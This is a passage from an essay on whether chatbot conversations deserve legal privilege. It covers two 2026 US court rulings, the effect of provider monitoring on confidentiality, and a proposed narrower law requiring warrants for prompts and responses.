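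Two American rulings from February 2026 show how existing law handles such conversations. In *United States v. Heppner*, a businessman charged with fraud had used Claude to work out possible defences and later sent the resulting documents to his lawyers. Federal agents found the documents on devices they had seized. Judge Jed Rakoff held that the documents were not privileged. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Heppner could not expect confidentiality when Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data to others, including government authorities. Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude, and the result might have been different if they had.

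In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a woman represented herself in an employment case in Michigan. The company she was suing demanded records of her use of ChatGPT and similar tools. A magistrate judge refused because American law protects material that a party prepares for a lawsuit. A person usually loses that protection by revealing the material to an opponent, but the judge regarded ChatGPT as a tool, not a person, so she hadn't revealed anything to anyone by using it.

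Rakoff's reasoning suggests that safety monitoring can weaken a user's legal position even if nobody reads her chats, because it is harder to call them confidential when the provider reserves the right to review and disclose them. This should not be decisive, since an email to a lawyer remains privileged even though email companies scan messages for viruses and answer warrants. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the email goes to a lawyer, who owes the client a duty of secrecy.

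A privilege also deprives courts of evidence. The US Supreme Court accepted that loss for psychotherapists in *Jaffee v. Redmond* in 1996, partly because patients would not speak frankly without confidentiality, so much of the evidence would never exist. That argument is weaker for chatbots, because people already confide in them without any privilege. A blanket privilege would hide much evidence that exists now, including from people trying to prove that a chatbot harmed someone else. The argument would become stronger if news of arrests and court orders made users more guarded.

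Altman's privilege would mainly restrict courts and governments, and his exceptions would let OpenAI continue to scan conversations and escalate the most serious ones. The Brazilian farmer's case would probably still have reached the FBI. A user who wants protection from the provider needs limits on retention and access, which a privilege does not supply.

Congress could address the clearest problems with a narrower law. The law could require police to get a warrant for prompts and responses, and forbid warrants to identify everyone who typed a certain question. In civil cases, it could let courts order the disclosure of chats written by people outside the lawsuit only if a smaller sample or a search by a neutral expert would not be enough. It could also give users a right to object before a court sees conversations that resemble a consultation with a doctor or lawyer. The father with the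 photograph and the woman asking about her divorce would be better protected, and police could still get a warrant for the chats of someone planning a shooting.
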